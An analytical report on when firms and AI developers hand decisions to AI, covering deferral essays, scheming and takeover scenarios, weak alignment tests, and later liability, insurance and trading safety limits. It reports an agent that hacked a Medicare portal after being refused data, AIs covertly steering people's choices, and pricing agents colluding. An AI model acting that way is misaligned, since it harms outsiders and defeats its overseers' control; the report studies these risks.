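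Claude's sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so removing the wait could make a session up to five times as fast. The company would gain less, because one person can run many sessions at once. Strategic decisions also delay work much less than daily research decisions do, but as in the ransomware attack, human decisions take up a larger share of the time as AI speeds up the rest. For example, a week spent on approval adds about 6% to a four-month training project and 58% to a 12-day one.

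### Greenblatt's case for a rushed handover

Ryan Greenblatt makes the most detailed case for handing decisions to AIs in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay he published with Julian Stastny in February 2026. The essay comes from Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely when they may be untrustworthy. Greenblatt uses "deferring" to mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, deal with outside dangers such as a reckless competitor, and make strategic decisions.

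He argues that as AIs improve, a developer that avoids deferring to them becomes less competitive and eventually can't contain an AI that turns against it. A developer that can't get more time should therefore probably defer, he says, and should choose AIs only slightly above the minimum capability the job requires, which he puts at roughly the level of top human experts. He doesn't defend the claim about rushed developers, and spends most of the essay on how to defer safely.

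The arguments for choosing weaker AIs are better. Weaker AIs are less likely to scheme, that is, to pretend to share their developers' goals while working against them. People can supervise them more easily, and a thief or a rogue employee could do less harm with them. Greenblatt also thinks developers are wrongly biased toward training more powerful models, because handing over sounds more frightening. They may therefore keep training and put off preparing for the handover.

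One objection is that a smarter AI would finish the safety work sooner. Greenblatt replies that people will need months to prepare the handover anyway, so it matters little whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times as fast as they do. This is true for small jobs but not for large ones. After three months of preparation, a year's worth of human work would take 18 days at 20 times human speed and less than a day at 500 times. A decade's worth would take six months or one week, and Greenblatt does imagine projects of that size. His better reply is that the first AIs could decide whether to build a faster successor.

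The first AIs wouldn't have to be perfect. If they were good enough, they would improve their own alignment and judgment and then build even more trustworthy successors. Greenblatt calls this region of self-improvement the "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose the first generation has a 5% chance of producing an untrustworthy successor. The chance of getting through ten generations safely is about 60% if that risk stays the same, and about 90% if it halves with each generation. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured whether the risk would fall, stay level or rise as AIs become harder to understand. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach.

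Staying in the basin takes effort that could have gone into making AI more capable. Greenblatt measures this "tax" against the effort spent on capability, and thinks it could be negligible or as high as ten times that effort. A rival that doesn't pay the tax will catch up. If the two developers are otherwise equally fast and progress is proportional to effort, then

time until the rival catches up = lead × (1 + tax) / tax

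| Tax | Effort left for capability | Time with a one-month lead | Time with a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 11 months | 33 months |
| 100% | 50% | 2 months | 6 months |
| 1,000% | 9% | 1.1 months | 3.3 months |

A small lead is therefore enough only if the tax is low or the AIs can gain more time. Greenblatt suggests they could do this by lobbying for new policies, coordinating with foreign adversaries, or sabotaging them. Sabotage could provoke a nuclear-armed state. A developer that let AIs choose sabotage would be handing over a decision close to the decisions about escalation that most nuclear powers have promised to keep under human control.

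Greenblatt guesses that if the handover starts well, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead, though he puts a question mark after the figure. If the chance of a good start is 50% and a bad start always ends in failure, a 90% chance becomes 45% overall.

He also warns that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that buying more time would be "highly preferable". His essay is therefore advice for a developer that has already failed to slow down, and a company that cited his 90% as a reason to race would be misusing it.

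### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

A developer can keep every important decision in human hands and still be vulnerable to serious harm from its AI. Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes two things people often mean by handover. Handing over decisions covers both delegation and de facto delegation. Handing over trust means putting an AI in a position to do serious harm if it chose to, whoever makes the decisions. A programmer who lets an AI write most of a company's code has handed over some trust, because the AI could hide a security flaw in it. If the programmer also accepts every design the AI suggests, they have handed over decisions too.

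Kokotajlo compares a developer that relies on its AI for decisions to a child king who relies on a trusted vizier. The king's word is still law, but the vizier's views are the better guide to whether the kingdom will go to war. An AI can also be trustworthy and still be the wrong choice to set strategy, just as a charity's board might reject an honest, obedient candidate for chief executive because she would take risks the board dislikes.

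Kokotajlo expects developers to trust AIs too early and let them make decisions too late, though he isn't confident of this. AIs could then be powerful enough to seize control while people were still slowing down the useful work. The figures from Anthropic fit this pattern so far, since people there read almost none of what the AIs do but still approve the largest decisions. But the figures don't show that Anthropic trusted its AIs too early, because that depends on what the AIs could do if they turned against the company.

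In a long debate about the post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called "handing over trust" too vague to test. The commenter argued that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed over trust to them. The commenter preferred to ask how much oversight remains and how much power a single AI holds. Kokotajlo conceded that the comparison left him dissatisfied with his terms. LessWrong's reference page on the subject, *Handoff*, lists seven ways a handover can vary rather than giving a yes-or-no test. These include its scope, how easily people could reverse it and who knows about it.

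Greenblatt argued that handing over trust could make sense even if there is a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, because the alternatives may be worse. He set three conditions for handing over decisions: the AIs must be wise and competent even at tasks that are extremely hard to check, really try to do those tasks well, and not seek power for themselves. He thinks the first two may be the larger obstacles in practice. Someone replied, urging him not to normalise trusting untrustworthy AIs just because somebody will probably do it.

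### The case for AIs that reflect on morality

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes further and argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs even if nothing forces them to. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. He expects AIs to become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and better able to keep up with fast events. He wants them to revise their moral views through argument, because every past society has made terrible moral mistakes and ours probably does too.

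This gives a developer in a race little support. Bentham's Bulldog mainly asks whether to hand over decisions, not when, and wants a lot of evidence first. The AIs should show no sign of scheming, have stable preferences, be good at philosophy and have a record of sound lower-stakes decisions, such as those involved in running a company. An AI developer's plan for superintelligence has much higher stakes, so AIs would be given that decision much later, and a race leaves little time to collect the evidence.

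An obvious objection is that people would lose their say over the future, even if the AIs were kind. He replies that most future minds may be digital, and a society run by people might deny all of them a say. He adds that people could keep control of the solar system and leave the rest of space to AI. He also argues that democracy may matter mainly because it leads to good decisions, and that voters already hand power to representatives.

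The comparison with representatives is weak, because voters can remove representatives at the next election. The reply about digital minds depends on whether such minds can be conscious, though Bentham's Bulldog argues that even a small chance matters because there could be so many of them. In Forethought's podcast he also discusses political routes to a handover, such as electing an AI as a representative, which people could at least consent to. A company that hands over its strategy to protect a three-month lead makes the choice for everyone, though nobody elected its managers. Bentham's Bulldog shares some of this worry and suggests an international project or a rule that AIs from several developers must agree on a plan.

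### Whether waiting costs more than a mistake

The argument for a rushed handover assumes that a worse developer will take the lead if this one waits. Suppose a handover today would have a 60% chance of going well, and three more months of work would raise that to 75%. In those months a careless rival might hand over first, with only a 40% chance of success. Waiting is better if the chance of being overtaken is below about 43%. If the rival's chance of success were also 60%, waiting would never be worse.

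The conclusion therefore depends heavily on what the developer thinks of its rival, and the rival may think the same of it. If two developers each expect a reckless competitor to overtake them, both will hand over at 60%, although both could have reached 75%. This is the assurance game again, and an agreement to slow down could help both. People who reject any handover during a race can accept the whole calculation and still object that it treats the race as fixed. Developers who treat a dangerous handover as inevitable also have less reason to seek an agreement to slow down.

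A company's leader can lose more by waiting than everyone else does. Greenblatt imagines a leader who prefers a 90% chance of building superintelligence, with a 30% risk that AI takes over, to a 20% chance of building it with no such risk. The first option gives the leader about a 60% chance of building it without a takeover, three times as high as the second. Everyone else faces the extra risk but gains much less from this particular leader winning. Such a leader might also ignore an AI that advised slowing down, and Greenblatt recognises that this would destroy some of the value of deferring to it.

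### Whether people could take the authority back

A handover is less dangerous if people can reverse it. Bentham's Bulldog says an early handover should include a legal process through which people could retake control. Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, thinks the AIs might return authority themselves. They might do so because they have finished a limited task, or because they find that they can't make themselves trustworthy at the next level of capability. They might also discover that they are misaligned but still be honest enough to hand back control. Nardo therefore advises against dismantling human decision-making institutions in the meantime.

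That is sensible advice, but in each of Nardo's cases the AI cooperates. A scheming AI would have no reason to hand anything back, and a legal right to remove it would be of little use if it controlled the computers it ran on. Kokotajlo uses the scenario *AI 2027* as an example. By about September 2027 in its race ending, the AIs are on course to take over, but executives and politicians keep arguing and giving orders for months afterwards, and the AIs obey those orders.

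Even an ordinary shutdown takes time. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI incident in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the agent two and a half hours after that. An AI working 30 times as fast as a person, a speed Greenblatt considers plausible, would do 75 hours of human work in those two and a half hours. Taking authority back from an AI would also slow the developer while its rival was still racing, so managers would have a reason to wait for clearer proof of a problem.

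As a compromise, Greenblatt suggests that humans keep making the strategic decisions while AIs do the research, if the AIs are trustworthy in everything except strategic choices. The developer would be less competitive for a while, but its managers would stay in practice and could still stop a training run. However, he isn't sure this would greatly lower the standard the AIs have to meet. In Kokotajlo's terms, the developer would still have handed over trust, because the AIs doing the research could corrupt their successors.

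### Whether anyone can recognise a trustworthy system

People would have to decide that an AI deserves authority before they can check how it uses that authority. Current tests aren't good enough to support that decision. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish the models Anthropic releases from "Hacker-Opus", a model its researchers had trained to be misaligned. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence that the released models are aligned, though the result doesn't show that they are misaligned.

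Greenblatt proposes harder tests. Researchers could ask an AI to reproduce unpublished work it can't have read, or to make progress in a field such as string theory, where people already know some of the answers. They could also train versions of the AI under weaker and weaker supervision. If behaviour on hard tasks barely changed from one version to the next, they would have some reason to expect good behaviour on tasks that nobody can supervise. A trial could last a fifth as long as the real project, so researchers wouldn't have to extrapolate far in time.

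But it could take people months or years to check a project that would have taken them years to do, and Greenblatt doubts that the tests would give high assurance. He expects a "huge mess" if a developer has to run them in a few months. The tests also work only if the AI isn't scheming, which he assumes others have ruled out by separate means. His plan is most likely to work for a careful developer with months of lead, but he thinks scheming would probably account for most of the remaining risk in that case, and the plan doesn't address it.

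Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. But we know Carlsen is better because he has won so many games, whereas answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, as Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges in the sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?* An AI that keeps revising its values is also hard to certify, because a change could be moral progress or a fault. One reader, in a reply that Forethought published with the essay, asks who would audit such changes. Agreement between AIs from several developers would help only if they made different mistakes, and models trained in similar ways often make the same ones.

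Human approval may not catch a bad plan either. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The figure doesn't show how many would have chosen it anyway. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that developers test their managers with planted errors and disclose how many the managers catch. If managers miss many of them, the AI may in effect already be setting strategy, though the test wouldn't show whether it should be.

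## Who pays when early delegation goes wrong, and do markets correct it?

A developer that hands its strategy to an untrustworthy AI could harm people who have never used its products. Firms that delegate ordinary business decisions too early can do the same on a smaller scale. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged users and the public the most vulnerable, and AI developers and governing bodies the most responsible for reducing the risks. One risk was a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that this would cause a catastrophe within five years if no new precautions were taken. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The estimate is based on expert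 opinion, not on data about how often such catastrophes happen.

Saeri and colleagues call the mismatch between who is responsible and who is vulnerable a form of moral hazard, which usually means taking more risk because someone else would bear the harm. The mismatch alone doesn't make people reckless. Engineers are responsible for bridges they rarely cross, and most bridges stay up. The risk of recklessness depends largely on how much of the harm comes back to whoever made the decision.

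### The firm's test and everyone's test

In the two-firm game, a delegator bore an expected loss *L*, imposed *E* on its rival and gained *v* from deciding faster or more cheaply. Let *E* now include harm to customers, employees and the public as well. *L* is then internalised harm and *E* is externalised harm. Let *a* be the profit that the delegator takes from its rival, or keeps its rival from taking. The firm delegates if

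*a* + *v* > *L*

but everyone together gains only if

*v* > *L* + *E*

If a firm wins a $3 million profit that its rival would otherwise have earned, the firm has every reason to count that gain, but the rival's equal loss cancels it out in the total for everyone. In the original game, the leader gained 3 and the rival lost 5. The remaining 2 of the rival's loss is a real loss and belongs in *E*, unless customers received it through lower prices.

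With invented numbers, the two tests can give opposite answers:

| Decision | *a* | *v* | *L* | *E* | Firm's net gain | Everyone's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering stock | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Buying a company | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Setting prices recklessly | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 3.5 | −5.5 |

Firms can also delegate too late. If a bank's AI catches fraudsters before they reach other banks, *E* is negative, and the bank may delegate later than is best for everyone.

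If courts, regulators and angry customers return a share *s* of the external harm to the firm, it delegates only if *a* + *v* is greater than *L* + *sE*. Reckless pricing becomes unprofitable once *s* is above 58%. But delegating the acquisition is still profitable when *s* is 100%, because the firm gains 4 and loses 3. The firm keeps the profit it wins from its rival even if it pays for all the harm it causes, and a competitor generally can't sue just because it lost business. Even perfect liability would therefore leave some pressure to delegate early.

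### What a market needs to correct a mistake

A market can correct early delegation by itself if the resulting loss is soon visible, can be traced to the delegated decision, and falls on the firm that delegated, and if that firm survives it. The firm then takes back the authority it gave the AI, and its rivals see a reason not to delegate early themselves.

| | Reordering stock | Buying a company |
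|---|---|---|
| Visible | Yes, as unsold boxes or empty shelves | Partly, since nobody sees the company without the deal |
| Prompt | Within weeks | After years |
| Attributable | Usually | Rarely, because managers and markets have changed |
| Borne by the delegator | Almost entirely | Mostly, but staff and lenders suffer too |
| Survivable | Yes | Not always |

The same causes make the acquisition fail several conditions at once. Without a comparison, no one can tell how large the loss is or what caused it. The long wait also gives the executives who approved the deal time to collect their bonuses and leave, so the loss falls on the company and may not affect them.

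When decisions can't be checked, a bad bet can also look good. Suppose delegating strategy raises a firm's growth from 10% to 20% a year but adds a 10% chance of ruin each year. After five years, 59% of the delegating firms survive, at about 2.5 times their original size, while a firm that didn't delegate has grown to 1.6 times its original size. If we count the ruined firms as zero, the delegating firms average less than 1.5 times their original size. A board that looks only at the survivors will wrongly conclude that delegating was the better strategy.

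Losses that come quickly can also be too large for a firm to survive comfortably. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, met every other condition, but faulty software lost it more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012.

### Pricing software that makes customers pay

Firms that delegate pricing to algorithms may suffer no loss. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examined how software for setting petrol prices, which became widely available in Germany in 2017, affected stations' profit margins. Nobody had published a list of the stations that used it, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing behaviour had changed abruptly. Most of the changes came around the time the software spread. Because stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, the researchers used adoption by a station's parent company to help isolate the software's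 effect.

Gas stations' margins rose after they adopted pricing software, but only where they had competitors nearby. In an earlier version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that margins in two-station markets rose only if both stations adopted. If the software had only improved demand forecasts, isolated stations should have benefited too, so this pattern suggests weaker competition. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, say more cautiously that the software may have softened competition. The main uncertainty is which stations used the software, because the study infers adoption from prices.

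These stations weren't in the race described by the two-firm game, because a station that adopted the software alone gained no margin. Margins rose once both had delegated, and drivers paid for the increase. The increase is mostly a transfer, like *a*, but from customers instead of a rival. A transfer leaves the dollar total unchanged, but it isn't neutral to anyone who cares more about drivers than about station owners. The market gives the stations no reason to switch the software off, because their margins are higher with it.

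Lawsuits over rent-setting software led to a settlement fund for renters, but only years later. Tenants sued the software company RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023, alleging that the software let landlords collude to raise rents. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court has approved the settlements, according to a filing on 15 October. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement site, puts the fund at $359,925,000 for people who rented from landlords using the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling companies deny wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices, and the court never decided who was right.

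That sum is hard to judge without knowing whether the software raised rents, and by how much. Suppose it raised them by 1%, and a million households each paid $1,500 a month throughout. Each would have overpaid about $1,275 and could recover $360 before lawyers' fees, so *s* would be at most 28%. If the software didn't raise rents, the companies paid for harm they didn't cause.

Governments have brought their own cases. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports one landlord's penalties, and its *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* covers two more settlements. A legal expert told Strupp that the tenants' settlement might not settle the wider dispute over algorithmic pricing. RealPage's software recommended rents that landlords could reject, so some of the conduct the plaintiffs challenged was advice or de facto delegation.

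Language models may keep prices high even without a shared supplier. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews experiments in which Fish and colleagues had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models settled on prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much higher the prices were.

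*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that such results may not carry over to real markets, where agents differ. Suppose two agents each earn 10 a period at a high price. One that undercuts the other earns 16 once, then 5 in every later period because the other retaliates. Undercutting pays if an agent values the next period at less than about 55% of the present one. An agent that values it at 50% therefore starts a price war, even if the other values it at 90% and would have kept the price high. Differences between firms could therefore protect customers, but that protection disappears if every firm buys a similar model and gives it similar instructions.

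Tenants had grounds to sue because they alleged that landlords colluded through a common supplier. American antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and two agents that independently learn to keep prices high may never make one. Customers would then pay more and have nobody to sue, and *s* would be close to zero.

### OpenAI's late and partial bill

OpenAI has recently had to pay for some harm that its AI caused to outsiders. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened from emails and texts released in Australia's parliament. In June 2026 the company asked an experimental agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research spending on medicines. On 19 June the agent failed to get restricted data from one Australian agency and hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security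 team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company emailed the agency on 10 September at an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed it until the next day.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that he called it "unacceptable" and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Investigators had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response. It also offered the affected agencies support and said it would pay for stronger cyber defences out of a $1 billion global fund, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

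OpenAI was also searching its records for similar cases, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day in computing. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, though a notice didn't necessarily mean that an agent had compromised anything (Zahn, *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*). Two months after disclosing an earlier accidental hack of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI still didn't know the full extent of what its agents had done (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*).

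OpenAI therefore bore costs, but they came from its own decisions and from political pressure, while Australian taxpayers paid for their government's investigation. The victim learned of the breach only because OpenAI looked for it and admitted it. A firm that kept fewer records, or read them less carefully, might have paid nothing, so *s* can be lowest for the firms that supervise their AI worst.

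Companies responsible for later incidents will probably face harsher consequences. Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) reports that Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government is also considering making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent such an incident. Such an offence could make a firm liable for poor precautions, which are easier to prove than an agent's intentions.

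American states are trying to make OpenAI pay for harm to the public as well. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight state attorneys general had sued the company, after Florida did so in June. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. The states have not yet proved their claims in court. ChatGPT had been on sale for years before they sued, so even if they win, OpenAI will have had a long time to profit from it before paying.

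The breach and the lawsuits concern harm that people could describe and trace to a product. Neither involves an AI that set a company's strategy, and the harm from a bad strategic decision would usually be harder to trace.

### What a lawsuit can recover

A lawsuit turns *E* into *L* only if the victims notice the harm, trace it to a firm, prove their case and collect the money. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the firm can expect to pay about 6% of the harm. At 80% each, it can expect to pay about 41%. American antitrust law lets successful plaintiffs claim three times their damages, which partly makes up for the cases that nobody brings, but defendants usually settle for much less.

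When a decision can't be checked, the hardest part of suing over it is proving the case. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the firm failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Someone who lost a job after a merger chosen by an AI can't show that a reasonable board would have refused the deal, or that the job would have survived without it. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim must still prove what caused the loss.

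Courts can more easily examine how a board decided than whether it decided well. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's supreme court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, even though the sale price was well above the market price. Directors who approved an AI's recommendation in ten minutes might face a similar claim. But Delaware soon let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies did so. The law also requires only an informed decision, so directors who hold long meetings but always agree with the AI may satisfy it.

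Victims can't collect more than the firm has, even with perfect proof. Suppose a company worth $1 billion delegates a decision with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the owners' expected loss is only $10 million. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

The problem is worse in a race because the firms have different amounts to lose. A struggling firm that will probably close anyway has a very small *L*, so it may delegate first. If its gamble works, a healthy rival with a great deal to lose has to decide whether to follow, so the most desperate firm can influence how soon more careful firms delegate.

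### What insurers can add

Insurance can compensate victims even when the firm can't, because the insurer pays them. It can also make the firm pay for the risk in advance. If an insurer charges an extra $2 million a year to cover an AI that acts without approval, *L* rises by $2 million before anything goes wrong. This works only if careless firms pay higher premiums than careful ones; otherwise, insurance lowers the cost of being careless.

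An insurer needs a record of past losses to set a premium, and decisions that nobody can evaluate don't produce that record. Insurers also rely on customers' losses happening independently, but thousands of customers using the same AI model could make the same mistake in the same week.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that also applies to policies for directors and officers, which usually pay when shareholders sue over a bad acquisition. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no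 plans to use them yet.

An insurance exclusion raises *L* for a solvent firm, because the firm must then pay any excluded claims itself. This gives it a reason to delegate later. A firm close to bankruptcy has little to lose with or without the exclusion, and its victims can no longer collect from the insurer.

Other insurers do cover AI, but for measurable performance. Armilla, a start-up that began selling cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025, insures companies against claims arising when an AI performs worse than expected. For example, the policy could pay if a chatbot that used to answer 95% of questions correctly drops to 85%. Nobody could write the same policy for an AI that buys companies, because there is no agreed success rate to measure it against. Insurance therefore encourages companies to check before they delegate mainly by making checkable decisions cheaper to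 delegate than uncheckable ones.

### The restraint that firms already show

Firms may not need much outside correction if their boards and concern for their reputations already keep them from delegating too early. Few of the large organisations in the TCS survey let AI agents act without approval across several functions, which is some evidence of this restraint. Directors also have a personal reason to be cautious, since they would be embarrassed to tell shareholders that an AI had made a bad decision for them. Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, also requires the board itself to approve a merger agreement.

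Markets punish some bad strategic decisions. Kenneth Lehn and Mengxin Zhao found in 2006 that chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs if investors disliked their acquisitions. An executive who let an AI choose a disastrous deal could expect to face the same risk. But the threat of dismissal didn't stop boards from approving very bad deals. Sara Moeller and colleagues calculated that investors in American acquirers lost $240 billion around the announcements of acquisitions made from 1998 to 2001.

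OpenAI has also given up some speed. The Straits Times reports that it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to meet its safety standards in internal tests, though Zahn describes the release as delayed. This is good evidence that a leading developer can hold back a product while competing with others. It is weaker evidence that concern for its reputation would have been enough to make OpenAI do so in a quieter year, because the company was already under investigation in Australia and was warning organisations about its agents almost every day.

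Reputational damage also depends on people learning what happened and whom to blame. A company can lose customers within a week of news that its portal was hacked, but it is unlikely to lose them because an AI rather than a director chose a bad acquisition.

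## What do safety limits in automated trading show?

In share trading, firms have already handed software nearly all decisions about when and how to place orders. Regulators have put automatic limits on the software rather than trying to put people back in charge of individual trades. A pre-trade risk control stops orders that break a set limit from reaching the market, and a circuit breaker halts trading for everyone when prices move beyond a set threshold. Both work without anyone judging whether a trade is wise, so they are a possible model for limiting decisions that nobody can check.

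### Why trading firms couldn't refuse

In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades. By 2010, automated systems carried out nearly all orders, and high-frequency firms, which can make more than a million trades a day, accounted for over half of the volume. Schapiro (2010) described this change in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, a speech she gave as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator.

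A market maker is a firm that makes money by always offering to buy and sell. Suppose one offers to sell a share for $100.01, and news then raises the share's value to $100.10. Until the market maker cancels its offer, anyone can buy at the old price and gain 9 cents, so rivals race to buy while the market maker races to cancel. Economists call this latency arbitrage. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react and would lose every time. A market maker that relied on people would have to charge more for each trade to cover these losses, and its customers would go elsewhere. The competition is almost entirely about speed, because everyone can see what the news means and only the fastest firm profits from it.

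In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the design of exchanges for the race to trade faster. An exchange processes orders one at a time, so one firm's order goes first even if every firm has the same equipment and gets the news at the same instant. They studied brief gaps between the prices of S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a New York fund that tracks the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from trading on one barely changed, even though firms had spent heavily on speed.

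Their remedy is to collect orders and match them all together, for example every tenth of a second. A firm 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than its rivals would then benefit only if news arrived in the last 10 microseconds before a match, which would happen about one time in 10,000.

A failed attempt to buy doesn't appear in the list of open orders, so normal exchange data omits most of the race. Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, instead used the messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other over 43 trading days in 2015, which included the failed attempts. They found about one race per minute in the shares of each of Britain's 100 largest companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. A race was worth only about £2 on average, but races made up about 22% of trading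 volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would make it 17% cheaper for investors to trade immediately. About £60 million a year was at stake in Britain, though the cost to an ordinary saver is tiny, at about 50p on a £10,000 trade. If other countries are similar, the total for share markets worldwide is about $5 billion a year, but this is a rough extrapolation with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

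Slower firms still survived. Firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the offers that race winners took, so they must have earned enough on other trades to cover these losses. They weren't necessarily cautious, since a firm can automate everything and still be slow.

Exchanges have had little reason to end the race for speed. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) argues that competition keeps trading fees low, but that exchanges profit from selling speed advantages, such as faster data and space next to their own computers. An exchange that made speed worthless would give up that income.

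### Twenty minutes in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell more than 5% in five minutes and recovered almost all of it in the next 90 seconds. This became known as the flash crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* includes the joint findings that the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, released that September. In New York time, the sequence was:

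- At 2:32 p.m., a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.
- High-frequency firms bought some of these contracts and soon began selling them too, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
- At 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Their price stopped falling and began to recover.
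- Meanwhile, many firms' programs had reacted to the sudden moves by withdrawing from individual shares. With few real offers left, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000.
- By about 3:00, most prices had returned to sensible levels.

The fund's program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. In one 14-second period, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. A price limit would have stopped the program without anyone having to diagnose this mistake. The cause of the fall is still disputed, and American prosecutors later blamed a British trader's fake orders for part of it.

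Much of the loss fell on people who had nothing to do with these programs. Many individual investors had placed stop-loss orders, which are meant to protect them by selling a share automatically if its price drops below a chosen level. Schapiro estimated that the crash triggered more than $2 billion of these orders. If each sold for 10% less than the day's closing price, a figure she chose for illustration, those investors lost over $200 million.

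The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. According to the SEC, they cancelled only those at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. Someone whose $10,000 of shares sold for a penny each therefore got the shares back, but someone who sold the same amount at half price lost $5,000 and could not get the trade reversed.

The crash also showed why a limit has to cover every place where people can trade. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture, a consulting firm, under its own rule for shares that moved too fast, but other exchanges didn't have to slow down. CME Group, which owns the Chicago futures exchange, notes that orders went to those other exchanges and Accenture kept falling, to one cent. CME had an interest in directing blame away from its own market, but its five-second pause did work on a contract that traded in only one place.

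### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million through software on 1 August 2012. The software followed fixed rules and did not use AI.

Knight's order router split customers' large orders into small ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained code called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted how many shares Power Peg had bought or sold, and never tested whether Power Peg would still stop when it should.

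In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program. The code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the code, and the firm had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

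Then 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. Power Peg filled them but didn't record that it had, so it kept sending more orders. Staff guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own.

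One account that collected these unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million. If Knight's positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second and would have reached that limit in under a second. But the limit didn't block anything. It relied on a person to know the limit, monitor a screen that didn't show it, and work out what to do.

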